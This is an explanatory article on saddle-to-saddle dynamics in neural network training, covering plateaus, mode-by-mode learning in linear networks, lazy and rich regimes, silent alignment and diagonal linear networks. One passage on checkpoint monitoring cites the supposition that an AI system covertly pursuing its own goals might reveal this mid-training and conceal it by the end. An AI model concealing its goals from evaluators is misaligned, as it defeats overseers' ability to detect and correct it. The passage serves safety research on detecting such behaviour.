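# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and theories of stagewise learning in neural networks

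## Plateaus, sudden drops and the question they raise

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a pattern in neural network training in which learning happens in stages separated by long periods of little progress. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. A loss curve plots the loss against training time. Many loss curves fall fast at first and then ever more slowly. Others stay almost level for a long stretch (a plateau), drop quickly, settle on a lower plateau, and drop again.

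*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) reports curves of the second kind from six small networks with quite different designs. One was linear, another slid small filters over its input, and a third was a simplified version of the attention mechanism in language models. Each curve had an intermediate plateau, during which the network computed a function that a network of the same design with a single unit could have computed. The next drop coincided with a change to a function that required two units.

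A theory of such curves has to explain the order in which the network learns the pieces, how long each plateau lasts, why the drops are so quick by comparison, and how large each drop is. Saddle-to-saddle theory tries to explain these features by a path through weight space that passes near one saddle point after another. Incremental learning is a broader term for learning functions of growing complexity one piece at a time, whether or not the loss shows clear plateaus. Proofs cover only some cases. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, and describes the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

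### The loss surface and its saddle points

Think of every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. The gradient at a place gives the direction of steepest ascent and how steep it is. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient again, and repeats; the learning rate sets the length of the step. Theorists usually study the limit of a very small learning rate, in which the steps merge into a continuous path. This limit is gradient flow, and its equation is

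dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², minus the squared length of the gradient. It can never rise, and it is nearly level only where the gradient is nearly zero. A plateau therefore puts the weights on very flat ground, and the natural suspect is a nearby point where the gradient vanishes altogether.

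Some points with zero gradient are minima, where no direction leads downhill and training ends. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but some direction still leads downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass. Gradient flow stays at a saddle point if it starts exactly there, but if it starts nearby it moves away, slowly at first.

The smallest example has two weights. A network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is to multiply by some positive number s. Its loss is

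L = ½(s − ab)².

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, arrived at this loss by breaking a larger linear network into independent parts. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

Both rates are zero wherever ab = s, where the loss is also zero, and at the origin, where a = b = 0 and the loss is s²/2. The origin is a saddle point because moving away from it along the line a = b lowers the loss, while moving away along a = −b raises it.

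Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly when they are tiny. Near the origin, the product ab is negligible next to s, and weights that start at a = b = ε grow approximately as ε times e^(st). This growth is exponential, but the loss barely changes because it depends on the product of the weights, which is still small. With s = 1, the weights can grow a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, while the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

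With s = 1 again and a start at a = b = 0.01, the loss stays above nine-tenths of its initial value for about 3.1 units of time. This plateau lasts 7.8 units from a start at 0.0001 and 12.4 from 0.000001. The fall from nine-tenths to one-tenth then takes about 1.8 units in all three cases. Small initialization, meaning starting weights so close to zero that training begins near the saddle point at the origin, therefore lengthens the plateau but not the drop.

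The same division of time holds for whole networks with two linear layers. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes a wait near each saddle point proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting size of the weights, followed by a move whose duration does not depend on that size. The wait is much longer when more layers start small, because each weight's growth then depends on a product of several small numbers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the first wait grows logarithmically with one over the starting size when two layers start small, and as a power of one over the starting size when three or more do. Layers that start at ordinary size do not change that scaling.

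### Modes, singular values and rank

The two-weight network has only one thing to learn, so its loss drops only once. For the loss to drop several times, the target must have several parts. In linear networks, these parts are the components of the target's singular value decomposition.

One example is a task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two target outputs, 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. The matrix for this task has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is the same pattern tripled, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Any input is a mixture of these two patterns, so the matrix does two separate things. It multiplies what the inputs have in common by 3 and their difference by 1.

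Every matrix can be described this way. Its singular value decomposition lists input patterns at right angles to one another, each paired with an output pattern and a strength. The patterns, scaled to length one, are the singular vectors, and the strengths are the singular values. In the example, each input pattern is identical to its output pattern, but usually they differ. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is two here. If we keep only the stronger part, we get a rank-one matrix with 1.5 in all four entries. Its output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original.

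For a linear network, the matrix to decompose is the input-output correlation matrix, which measures how strongly each output correlates with each input across the training examples. Each mode is a pair of this matrix's singular vectors, and the corresponding singular value is the mode's strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation matrix equals the target matrix, so the example has one mode of strength 3 and one of strength 1. Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, each mode follows the two-weight equations independently, with the mode's strength in place of s.

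That is enough to predict the loss curve. The loss begins at ½(3² + 1²) = 5. The network learns the strong mode first, which reduces the loss to 0.5. The weak mode grows at a third of the rate, so it takes roughly three times as long from the start of training, and learning it removes the last 0.5. The two strengths therefore determine the order, timing and size of the drops. Between the drops, the network stays near the rank-one matrix whose entries are all 1.5. This matrix is a saddle point because it gives the lowest loss possible with one mode, but learning the other mode would reduce the loss further.

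### Lazy and rich regimes

Whether training has a plateau depends on where it starts. Suppose the two-weight network begins at a = 10 and b = 0, with s = 1. The loss is 0.5, as it was near the origin, but the gradient on b is now large from the start. The loss decays exponentially to zero with no plateau. Over the whole run, b moves to about 0.1, while a barely changes, ending at about 10.0005.

This is a small example of the lazy regime. In lazy training, the internal features, which are the quantities that the hidden layers compute from the input, barely change; in rich training they change substantially. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares lazy training to a material that bends but keeps its inner structure, and rich training to one that deforms permanently. Simon, Kunin and colleagues also repeated a demonstration in which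 a network of 200 hidden neurons is trained to imitate one with three. When they scaled down the larger network's output by a factor of ten, its weights had to grow considerably, and they gathered around the directions of the three neurons to be imitated. When they multiplied the output by 30, tiny changes in the weights were enough to reduce the loss.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the relative size of the initial weights in different layers matters as well as their absolute size, and that a network whose weights all start small can still train lazily if one layer's weights start much larger than another's. Staged loss curves belong to the rich regime, but the shape of a curve does not reliably identify the regime. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights that already had the right low rank, and its loss fell exponentially,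 which is supposed to be a sign of lazy training, even though it reached a solution they class as feature learning. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) objects more broadly that feature learning is too varied for a two-way split to capture. The split still helps in deciding where to look for stages. For example, Simon and colleagues point to evidence that the fine-tuning of language models, their further training after the main run, is close to lazy, and saddle-to-saddle theory gives no reason to expect stages there.

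### What would count as a step

The pieces of structure in this theory are small, and they depend on the type of network. In a linear network, each piece is a mode. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it, each piece is a neuron, or a group of neurons acting as one, that adds a kink to the function. In a convolutional network, it is a kernel (one of the sliding filters), and in an attention model, it is a head, a unit that weighs how much each part of the input should contribute. Zhang and colleagues measure all of these on one scale, effective width, which is the smallest number of units that could compute the network's current function. Work on language models adds another kind of piece, the feature, in the narrower sense of a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

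A whole algorithm is more complex than any of these. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found something like a search procedure in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Of the 96 channels in the network's internal state, 59 hold planned moves. Some kernels start a plan at the boxes and the targets, and others extend it square by square from both ends. Negative signals at obstacles travel back along a path and erase it, and competition between overlapping paths leaves the strongest. When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels at each step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they wiped the other 37. A theory that predicts when one kernel appears would not yet predict when such a search begins to work, because the search needs all its parts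 at once. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent's representations of its plans improved over the same period of training in which it began to solve extra puzzles when given time to think. This links the representations to the ability, but it is consistent with one jump, several jumps or steady growth.

Does new computational structure generally arrive in discrete steps that an observer could detect? This question has three parts. Does the structure inside the network change in steps? Do the steps show in the aggregate loss, the average over all the data that a training curve usually plots? If not, could some other measurement show them?

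A network might learn a thousand modes of slowly declining strength, each in its own sharp step, and still have a smooth loss curve because the small drops are staggered. A single visible drop can also include several pieces learned together. When Zhang and colleagues made all the mode strengths equal, the linear network went from nothing to full rank in one drop. Rawal and DeWeese found something similar in deep nonlinear networks with one output, where a target containing several features led to one escape from the first saddle point, with all the features growing together in fixed proportions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) followed individual features through saved snapshots of language models and found that most begin to form around a specific point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. This shared starting point may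 not amount to a step, because a feature can start abruptly and then grow slowly.

AI safety researchers are interested in this question because developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive moments in training. If structure arrives in visible steps, the checkpoints could show when a worrying mechanism formed, or that none did. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda from 2023, proposes detecting such changes, locating them in the weights, and ideally preventing them or aborting the run. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from the evaluation company Apollo Research, gives a reason to assess models before training ends. A system that covertly pursues its own goals may reveal this midway through training and conceal it by the end, a combination the post rates as more likely than not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding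 AI from the Inside*, found no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes and re-checks the result from end to end. The 2023 agenda also acknowledges that its premise would fail if only a small fraction of the important structures formed abruptly and almost everything else built up with no marker. In that case, a record without steps would be very weak evidence that no dangerous mechanism had formed.

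The agenda rests on singular learning theory, which predicts stages from Bayesian statistics, whereas saddle-to-saddle theory concerns the dynamics of gradient training.

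## The two-layer linear network, solved exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found an exact solution for gradient training of the two-layer linear network, which gives the length of every plateau and the size of every drop. If the inputs are whitened and the starting weights are aligned, the network reduces to copies of the two-weight loss, one for each mode. The simplest form of the solution also assumes that the two layers start at equal size. These assumptions limit how far the result applies to other networks.

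### From two matrices to separate modes

The network multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to get the activity of its hidden neurons, and multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get its output. With a squared-error loss, gradient flow gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx),
τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ.

Here Σyx is the input-output correlation matrix, Σxx is the input correlation matrix, ᵀ denotes the transpose, and the time constant τ is one over the learning rate. The bracket is the error, the part of the correlations that the network does not yet reproduce. Each layer changes at a rate given by this error multiplied by the other layer, so the equations of motion are nonlinear in the weights, even though the output is linear in the input.

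Whitened inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes Σxx the identity matrix and removes it from the equations. The data then enter only through Σyx. Its singular value decomposition supplies the modes, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength s. Saxe and colleagues rewrote the weights in terms of these patterns. For mode α, the vector a_α lists the connections from its input pattern to the hidden neurons, and b_α lists the connections from the hidden neurons to its output pattern. In these coordinates,

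τ da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ (a_α·b_γ) b_γ,

where the sum runs over all the other modes γ. The equation for b_α is the same with a and b exchanged. In the first term, the two halves of one mode make each other grow until their product reaches s_α. The sum is a competition between modes, which pushes them towards using different directions among the hidden neurons.

The competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start. It vanishes if every mode begins with a hidden direction of its own, at right angles to the others, with a_α and b_α both pointing along it. In the task with matrix rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, one hidden neuron could take the sum of the inputs and feed both outputs equally, while a second neuron took their difference and fed the outputs with opposite signs. All the products between different modes are then zero, and the equations keep them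 at zero. These aligned settings form an invariant manifold, meaning a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it is exactly on it. On this manifold each mode needs only two numbers, the lengths a and b, which follow the two-weight equations, now with the time constant:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The example has four fixed points, in which the network has learned neither mode, only the strong one, only the weak one, or both. Their losses are 5, 0.5, 4.5 and 0, respectively. The first three are saddle points, and training from small, equal initial values passes near two of them, the origin and the one with only the strong mode. With a single hidden neuron, the network can do no better than learn the strong mode, so the loss doesn't drop a second time.

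### The conserved quantity and the sigmoid

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b gives the same right-hand side, so a² and b² change at the same rate and their difference, a² − b², stays constant throughout training. This reflects a symmetry of the loss, which doesn't change when a is doubled and b is halved.

A small initial difference between the weights becomes negligible. Weights that begin at 0.001 and 0.002 have a² − b² = −0.000003. If s = 1, both end near 1 and differ by only 0.0000015. A large difference persists, so a network that starts at a = 10 and b = 0 ends with a almost unchanged.

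Now let u = ab, the strength with which the network currently expresses the mode. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. If the two layers start equal they stay equal, a² + b² becomes 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

The speed of learning is proportional both to what the network has learned and to what is left. It is low at the start, when u is small, and low again at the end, when s − u is small. The solution is the S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid,

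u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value of u. An easier way to read it is through the ratio of what has been learned to what has not, u/(s − u), which simply grows as e^(2st/τ) from beginning to end.

Solving the formula for time shows that a mode takes (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small value ε to within ε of its strength s. The learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the mode's strength and depends only logarithmically on the starting value. Plain gradient descent thus learns stronger modes first, but an optimizer that moved all singular directions at equal speed would remove this ordering.

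### When do two modes make two stages?

Take τ = 1 and the strengths 3 and 1 from the example. A start with u₀ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to weights of 0.001, and u₀ = 0.01 to weights of 0.1. The formula gives these times:

| Starting value u₀ | Mode strength | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
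| 0.01 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

From the smaller start, the second rise begins about three units of time after the first ends. The loss stays between 0.51 and 0.49 from roughly t = 3.0 to t = 4.6, and at its flattest it falls by 0.0025 per unit of time. From the larger start, the weak mode starts rising before the strong one has finished, so the loss curve bends between the two rises instead of flattening into a plateau. The loss always falls by at least about 0.28 per unit of time there, and the weak mode alone never lowers it by more than 0.30 per unit of time.

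The rise from 10 to 90 percent lasts (τ/2s) ln 81 whatever the value of u₀, which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak one. Shrinking u₀ therefore makes a stage sharper only relative to the wait before it, and the effect is slow. The strong mode's rise lasts 29 percent as long as its half-learning time when u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and still 15 percent as long when u₀ = 10⁻¹².

The gap between the strengths matters even more. For strengths not too far from one, two rises stay separate only if ln(1/u₀) exceeds roughly 2.2 (s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂). With strengths 3 and 1, u₀ has to be below about 0.007, but with strengths 3 and 2.5, it has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The same network with the same small initial weights can therefore learn in clear stages on one dataset and show no clear stages on another.

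In one sense, the second drop in the loss is gradual. While the weak mode is small, it grows tenfold every 1.15 units of time, starting from the first moment of training. By the time the strong mode is 90 percent learned, the weak one has grown 300-fold, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and its growth rate has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line throughout the plateau, and the loss drops when the mode becomes large enough to affect it. An observer who knew which pattern to look for, and could measure it that finely, could predict the drop long before it came, but knowing the pattern in advance is hard. In ordinary training on random batches, fluctuations might also hide so small a number.

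### One layer, or two unequal ones

A single weight matrix can compute everything that the two-layer linear network can. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how such a one-layer network learns the same task. Each mode follows τ du/dt = s − u, so it approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on its strength. From a zero start, both modes in the example are half learned at t = 0.69, and the loss decays as 5e^(−2t), with no plateau. The stages therefore come from multiplying two layers that both start small, which makes growth depend on what the network has already learned. A task with separable parts does not produce them alone.

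The stages also disappear when the two layers' weights have very different magnitudes. If D is the conserved difference a² − b², then a² + b² = √(D² + 4u²), and the general equation is du/dt = √(D² + 4u²)(s − u)/τ. When |D| is much larger than the mode strengths, the square root is almost constant and every mode approaches its target at about the same rate, |D|/τ. With D = 100, the modes of strength 3 and 1 are both half learned after about 0.007 units of time.

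Dominé and colleagues proved the corresponding result for whole matrices, assuming that the imbalance between the layers is the same in every hidden direction. Each mode follows the sigmoid as the imbalance goes to zero, and a plain exponential as it grows without limit in either direction. They also assumed whitened inputs and, for this theorem, aligned starting weights, so the change from staged to smooth learning comes only from the relative size of the layers.

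### How well the formula matches simulations

Saxe and colleagues' formula assumes that the network starts in exact alignment with the task, which would not happen in practice, so they compared it with networks that started from small random weights. Their training set had 32 input patterns, the leaves of a binary tree with five levels of branching, and each pattern had 1,000 features. A feature's value passed down the tree from the root and had a 10 percent chance of flipping along each branch, so patterns on neighbouring branches tended to share features.

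They trained a linear network with 32 hidden neurons on this data, and a second network whose hidden neurons applied tanh, a function that flattens out for large inputs. They tracked the modes in the tanh network by computing the correlations between its inputs and its own outputs during training, then measuring how much of each target mode these correlations contained. They plotted seven modes, from the strongest to one of the weakest, alongside the curves given by the sigmoid formula with u₀ = 10⁻⁶.

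Both networks learned the modes one after another, along S-shaped curves close to the predicted ones but somewhat later. Saxe and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the modes and, in the tanh network, also to saturating neurons. They call the formula a reasonable approximation and warn that the agreement with the tanh network probably depends on the problem. That warning seems right, because tanh is nearly linear only for small inputs. The theory should therefore hold early in training from small weights, but there is no reason to expect it to hold once the neurons begin to saturate.

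Whitening is a strong assumption, since real inputs such as the pixels of an image are highly correlated. The derivation also works in one other case, when the directions in which the inputs vary match the task's input patterns. If the inputs have variance v along a mode's pattern, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − vu)/τ. The correlation strength s still sets the speed, but the mode now ends at s/v. A pattern that varies a lot in the data has a large s even when its effect on the output is modest, so the network learns it early. Saxe and colleagues found that the directions and patterns approximately match in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

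### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In the 2018 paper, Saxe and the same two colleagues use the solution to try to explain a pattern from psychology. Children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, and long periods with little change can end in a quick reorganization of what they know. Nonlinear networks had shown a similar pattern in earlier simulations, where they separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species.

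In their smallest example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. The correlation matrix for this data has four modes, with strengths in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1. The strongest mode describes what all the items have in common. The second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

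The network therefore learns the broad distinction first, because it accounts for more of the data. The solution also gives the size of each drop in the loss. From small initial weights, the loss falls by 58 percent of its initial value, then by 25 percent, and then by 17 percent. The four modes produce only three drops because the two finest distinctions are equally strong and are learned together, so counting drops in the loss curve would undercount the modes by one.

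Between drops in the loss, the network can make predictions that nothing in its data supports. Of the four items, only the canary can fly, so once the network has learned the first mode, it predicts a quarter of the full value of "can fly" for every item. The prediction for the salmon rises to a half after the network separates animals from plants, and falls to zero only when it separates the canary from the salmon. The total loss keeps falling even while the salmon's error on this property grows. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones, and they prove that a one-layer network never makes them. Individual predictions can therefore show a stage more clearly than the loss does, since they may rise in one stage and reverse in the next.

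The network learns stronger modes first, so whether it learns broad distinctions before fine ones depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues calculated the mode strengths for items on a tree and found larger values for broader distinctions, but they also constructed hierarchies in which a middle or lower level has the strongest modes. This happens when neighbouring categories at that level differ so much that their features are negatively correlated. The network then learns the narrower categories first.

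A category can also be too weak to be learned. Suppose that Kₒ items share K_f features, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f features that otherwise occur at random. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as the signal-to-noise ratio times KₒK_f/√(NₒN_f), and find that the network picks out the category only if its coherence exceeds one. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with a signal-to-noise ratio of one, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. With 30 items, the coherence is 0.95, so the network does not learn the category and no stage in the loss curve corresponds to it, however small the starting weights are.

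### Silent alignment

The formula for aligned weights also works for random ones because training aligns the weights before the loss changes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

The analysis starts with a network that has a single output and whitened inputs, so the task has one mode, with strength s and input direction β. While all the weights are small, the network's output is negligible and the error is essentially the whole target, which makes the equations linear. The part of the first layer that points along β and the matching part of the second layer make each other grow as e^(st), while the rest of the first layer stays at its initial size. After a time of order 1/s, the weights point mainly along β, but the loss begins to fall only at a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the initial size of the weights.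 The gap between these two times grows as σ shrinks.

The conserved quantity has a matrix version, which measures the difference between the layers. It starts near zero and cannot change, so the first layer must become a rank-one matrix that shares its hidden direction with the second. The network is therefore very close to the invariant manifold by the time the loss starts to fall, and the sigmoid formula applies.

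In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the weights start at 0.001. By t = 1, the strong mode's weights have grown by a factor of about 20 and the weak mode's by a factor of less than 3. A random mixture of the two modes has become mostly the strong one, while the loss has fallen by only about 0.02 percent.

Atanasov and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to track alignment. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another. At the start, the kernel of their linear network is equally large in every direction. During silent alignment it becomes largest along β, and from then on only its overall size grows. They showed that the trained network computes almost the same function as kernel regression, a standard method for fitting data with fixed features, when the regression uses the final kernel. In this setting, the network therefore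 completes its feature learning during the plateau, and only the scale of its function grows as the loss drops.

The effect also appeared in nonlinear networks trained on whitened data. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel aligned with the target by about t = 50, but the loss did not begin to change until about t = 300. A small residual network, a deep architecture used for image recognition, behaved similarly on 100 colour photographs, even though Atanasov and colleagues trained it with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's steps.

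With several modes, the result holds only if the slowest alignment finishes before the fastest learning begins, which requires 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) ln(s_max/u₀). With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and strengths 3 and 1, the two sides are about 1 and 5. If the weaker strength were 0.1, they would be about 10 and 5, and the network would learn its strong mode while it was still aligning with the weak one. A wide spread of strengths therefore separates the drops in the loss, but it also means that more of the alignment happens while the loss is falling.

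The other condition is that the data are whitened. Without whitening, the first layer initially turns towards the direction most correlated with the target, Σxxβ, and has to turn again towards β as the loss falls. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by whitening photographs to different degrees. The less they whitened the data, the longer the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell, and the loss curve showed many timescales instead of a single sigmoid. Kernel regression with the final kernel also described the trained network less well, although it still did much better than regression with the initial kernel. Natural images are closer to the unwhitened end, so in practice the kernel should rarely finish turning before it starts to grow. Depth also makes the two phases less distinct, because with three or more layers the alignment time and the learning time depend on the starting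 size in the same way, though alignment still came first in their simulations.

### Very many modes

A real dataset has far more than two modes, and many of their strengths lie close together. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, from October 2026, proves what happens as the number of modes goes to infinity. It assumes that the inputs are whitened and that the input, hidden and output layers and the number of modes in the target all grow in proportion to one another. One layer starts at zero and the other as a random matrix with perpendicular columns, scaled so that its squared size is proportional to a small number ρ. Unlike the starting weights in the 2013 solution, these contain no information about the task.

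Learning still has two phases. At any fixed time, as ρ goes to zero, the loss stays at its initial value while the network's singular directions turn towards those of the target. How quickly they align depends on the gaps between the strengths of the target's modes. With finitely many modes, the error in the k strongest directions, taken together, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the gap between the strengths of modes k and k + 1. In the infinite limit, convergence is still exponential if there is a gap at that point in the range of strengths. Where the strengths form a continuum, the proof guarantees only that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, because directions of almost equal strength are slow to separate.

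The second phase takes place at times proportional to ln(1/ρ). After a time c ln(1/ρ), the network has fully learned every mode stronger than 1/(2c) and nothing of the weaker ones, unless it runs out of hidden neurons first. With finitely many modes of different strengths, the loss falls in a staircase, which simulations with 24 and 96 input dimensions approached as ρ decreased. With infinitely many modes whose strengths fill a continuous range, the loss falls smoothly as the threshold 1/(2c) decreases.

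Suppose, for example, that the strengths fill the range from 1 to 2 evenly. The loss is flat until c = 1/4, when the threshold reaches the strongest modes. It then falls with no further plateaus, with about a third of it remaining at c = 1/3 and none at c = 1/2. The first plateau remains because there is a strongest mode. Each mode still switches from unlearned to learned in a time much shorter than the wait before it, but the total loss combines so many of these staggered sigmoids that no single one is visible.

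These two results do not conflict, because they take their limits in different orders. For any fixed number of distinct strengths, the steps return if u₀ is small enough, but it may have to be extremely small. If 100 modes had strengths spaced evenly from 1 to 2, neighbouring rises in the middle of the range would separate only for u₀ below about 10⁻²⁸⁰. The weights would then have to start near 10⁻¹⁴⁰, which is far too small for single-precision arithmetic to store, so a simulation at that precision could not separate these rises.

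Gaps in the range of strengths restore the plateaus. If half the modes had strengths between 4 and 5 and the other half between 1 and 2, the threshold would cross the gap between c = 1/8 and c = 1/4, and the loss would stay level throughout. Each visible stage would then correspond to a cluster of modes.

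## The diagonal linear network, where the whole path is proved

The exact solution for the two-layer linear network requires whitened inputs, so that each mode grows independently. Real inputs are correlated, so learning to use one changes what the others can still contribute. The diagonal linear network is simple enough to analyze this interaction throughout training. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, a short algorithm gives every saddle on the path and the time of every jump. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) lists this network among the few cases where saddle-to-saddle dynamics have been rigorously proved.

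### A regression with each coefficient split in two

The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, as ordinary linear regression does, but each coefficient is the product of two weights, β_i = u_i v_i. In vector form this is β = u ⊙ v, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The loss over n examples is

L(β) = (1/2n) Σ (β·x_j − y_j)².

Let g_i = −∂L/∂β_i. This is the correlation of input i with the residual, the part of the target that the network does not yet reproduce. Gradient flow on the weights gives

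du_i/dt = g_i v_i,  dv_i/dt = g_i u_i.

These are the two-weight equations again, except that g_i now depends on all the coefficients at once.

The loss is convex in β, so it has no saddle points as a function of β. Splitting the coefficients creates saddle points, because the gradient on the weights u_i and v_i is also zero when both weights are zero, whatever the value of g_i. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle point. They also showed that the coefficients at a saddle point minimize the loss among all vectors with zeros in the same places, so each saddle point is the best fit that uses only a particular subset of the inputs.

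### Why the limit consists of jumps

Pesme and Flammarion start every u_i at √2α and every v_i at zero, so all the coefficients begin at zero and α sets the scale of the weights. If G_i(t) is the integral of g_i from the start of training to time t, then u_i + v_i grows as e^(G_i) and u_i − v_i shrinks as e^(−G_i). Multiplying out gives

β_i(t) = α² sinh(2G_i(t)).

We measure time in units of ln(1/α), so that t = τ ln(1/α), and define s_i = G_i/ln(1/α). For small α, the size of β_i is then roughly ½α^(2(1−|s_i|)). A coefficient is negligible while s_i lies strictly between −1 and 1, and it reaches ordinary size when s_i reaches either endpoint. If s_i went past an endpoint, the coefficient would grow without bound as α shrinks, which Pesme and Flammarion proved cannot happen. In the limit α → 0, s_i therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the coefficient can be positive only while s_i = 1 and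 negative only while s_i = −1.

These rules allow only one path if the inputs satisfy a technical condition that excludes accidental dependencies. Data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. The theorem is that, as α goes to zero, the coefficients at time τ ln(1/α) converge to a piecewise-constant process. This process stays at one saddle point, jumps to the next, and ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The convergence is uniform over any closed interval of τ that contains no jump. It cannot be uniform across a jump, because continuous paths cannot converge uniformly to a discontinuous one.

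The jumps were also the main difficulty in the proof, because the coefficients move arbitrarily fast there in rescaled time. Pesme and Flammarion showed that the total length of the path stays bounded however small α is. They then replaced time with a new variable, the sum of the time elapsed and the distance travelled. A jump takes up a finite interval of this variable, so the limit includes the path between the two saddle points.

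The ℓ1 norm matters when there are fewer examples than inputs, because many solutions then fit perfectly. Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2. Gradient descent on the coefficients themselves, starting from zero, ends at (0.8, 0.4), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.2. The diagonal network ends at (1, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is 1, and does not use the weaker input.

### The algorithm

The calculation starts with β = 0, s = 0 and τ = 0, and repeats four steps until the gradient of L is zero.

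1. Compute the correlations g = −∇L(β) at the current saddle point.
2. For each input with a nonzero correlation, compute the time until s_i reaches its limit, which is (1 − s_i)/g_i if g_i is positive and (1 + s_i)/|g_i| if it is negative. The shortest of these times, Δ, is the length of the plateau.
3. Add Δ to τ and Δg to s.
4. Move to the β that minimizes L subject to β_i ≥ 0 where s_i = 1, β_i ≤ 0 where s_i = −1, and β_i = 0 everywhere else.

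The loss falls at every round, so the algorithm never visits a saddle point twice and needs at most 2^d rounds. Researchers in compressed sensing, the recovery of signals from few measurements, already used the same algorithm under the name "adaptive inverse scale space method". Pesme and Flammarion learned of this earlier work after submitting their paper.

In a simple example, three uncorrelated inputs have variance one, and their correlations with the target are 4, 2 and 1. Learning one coefficient does not affect the other correlations, so each s_i grows at a constant rate and reaches 1 at τ = 1/4, 1/2 and 1. At these times, the coefficients jump from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0), then (4, 2, 0), then (4, 2, 1), and the loss drops from 10.5 to 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

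Now let x₁ and x₂ have covariance ρ, and choose the target so that the initial correlations are still 4, 2 and 1. The coefficient of x₁ still jumps to 4 at τ = 1/4, when s₂ = 0.5. The jump removes part of the target that x₂ could also explain, so the correlation of x₂ with the residual falls to 2 − 4ρ. The jump for x₃ stays at τ = 1 for every ρ.

| Covariance ρ | Correlation of x₂ after the first jump | Jump time for x₂ | Final β₂ |
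|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | never | 0 |
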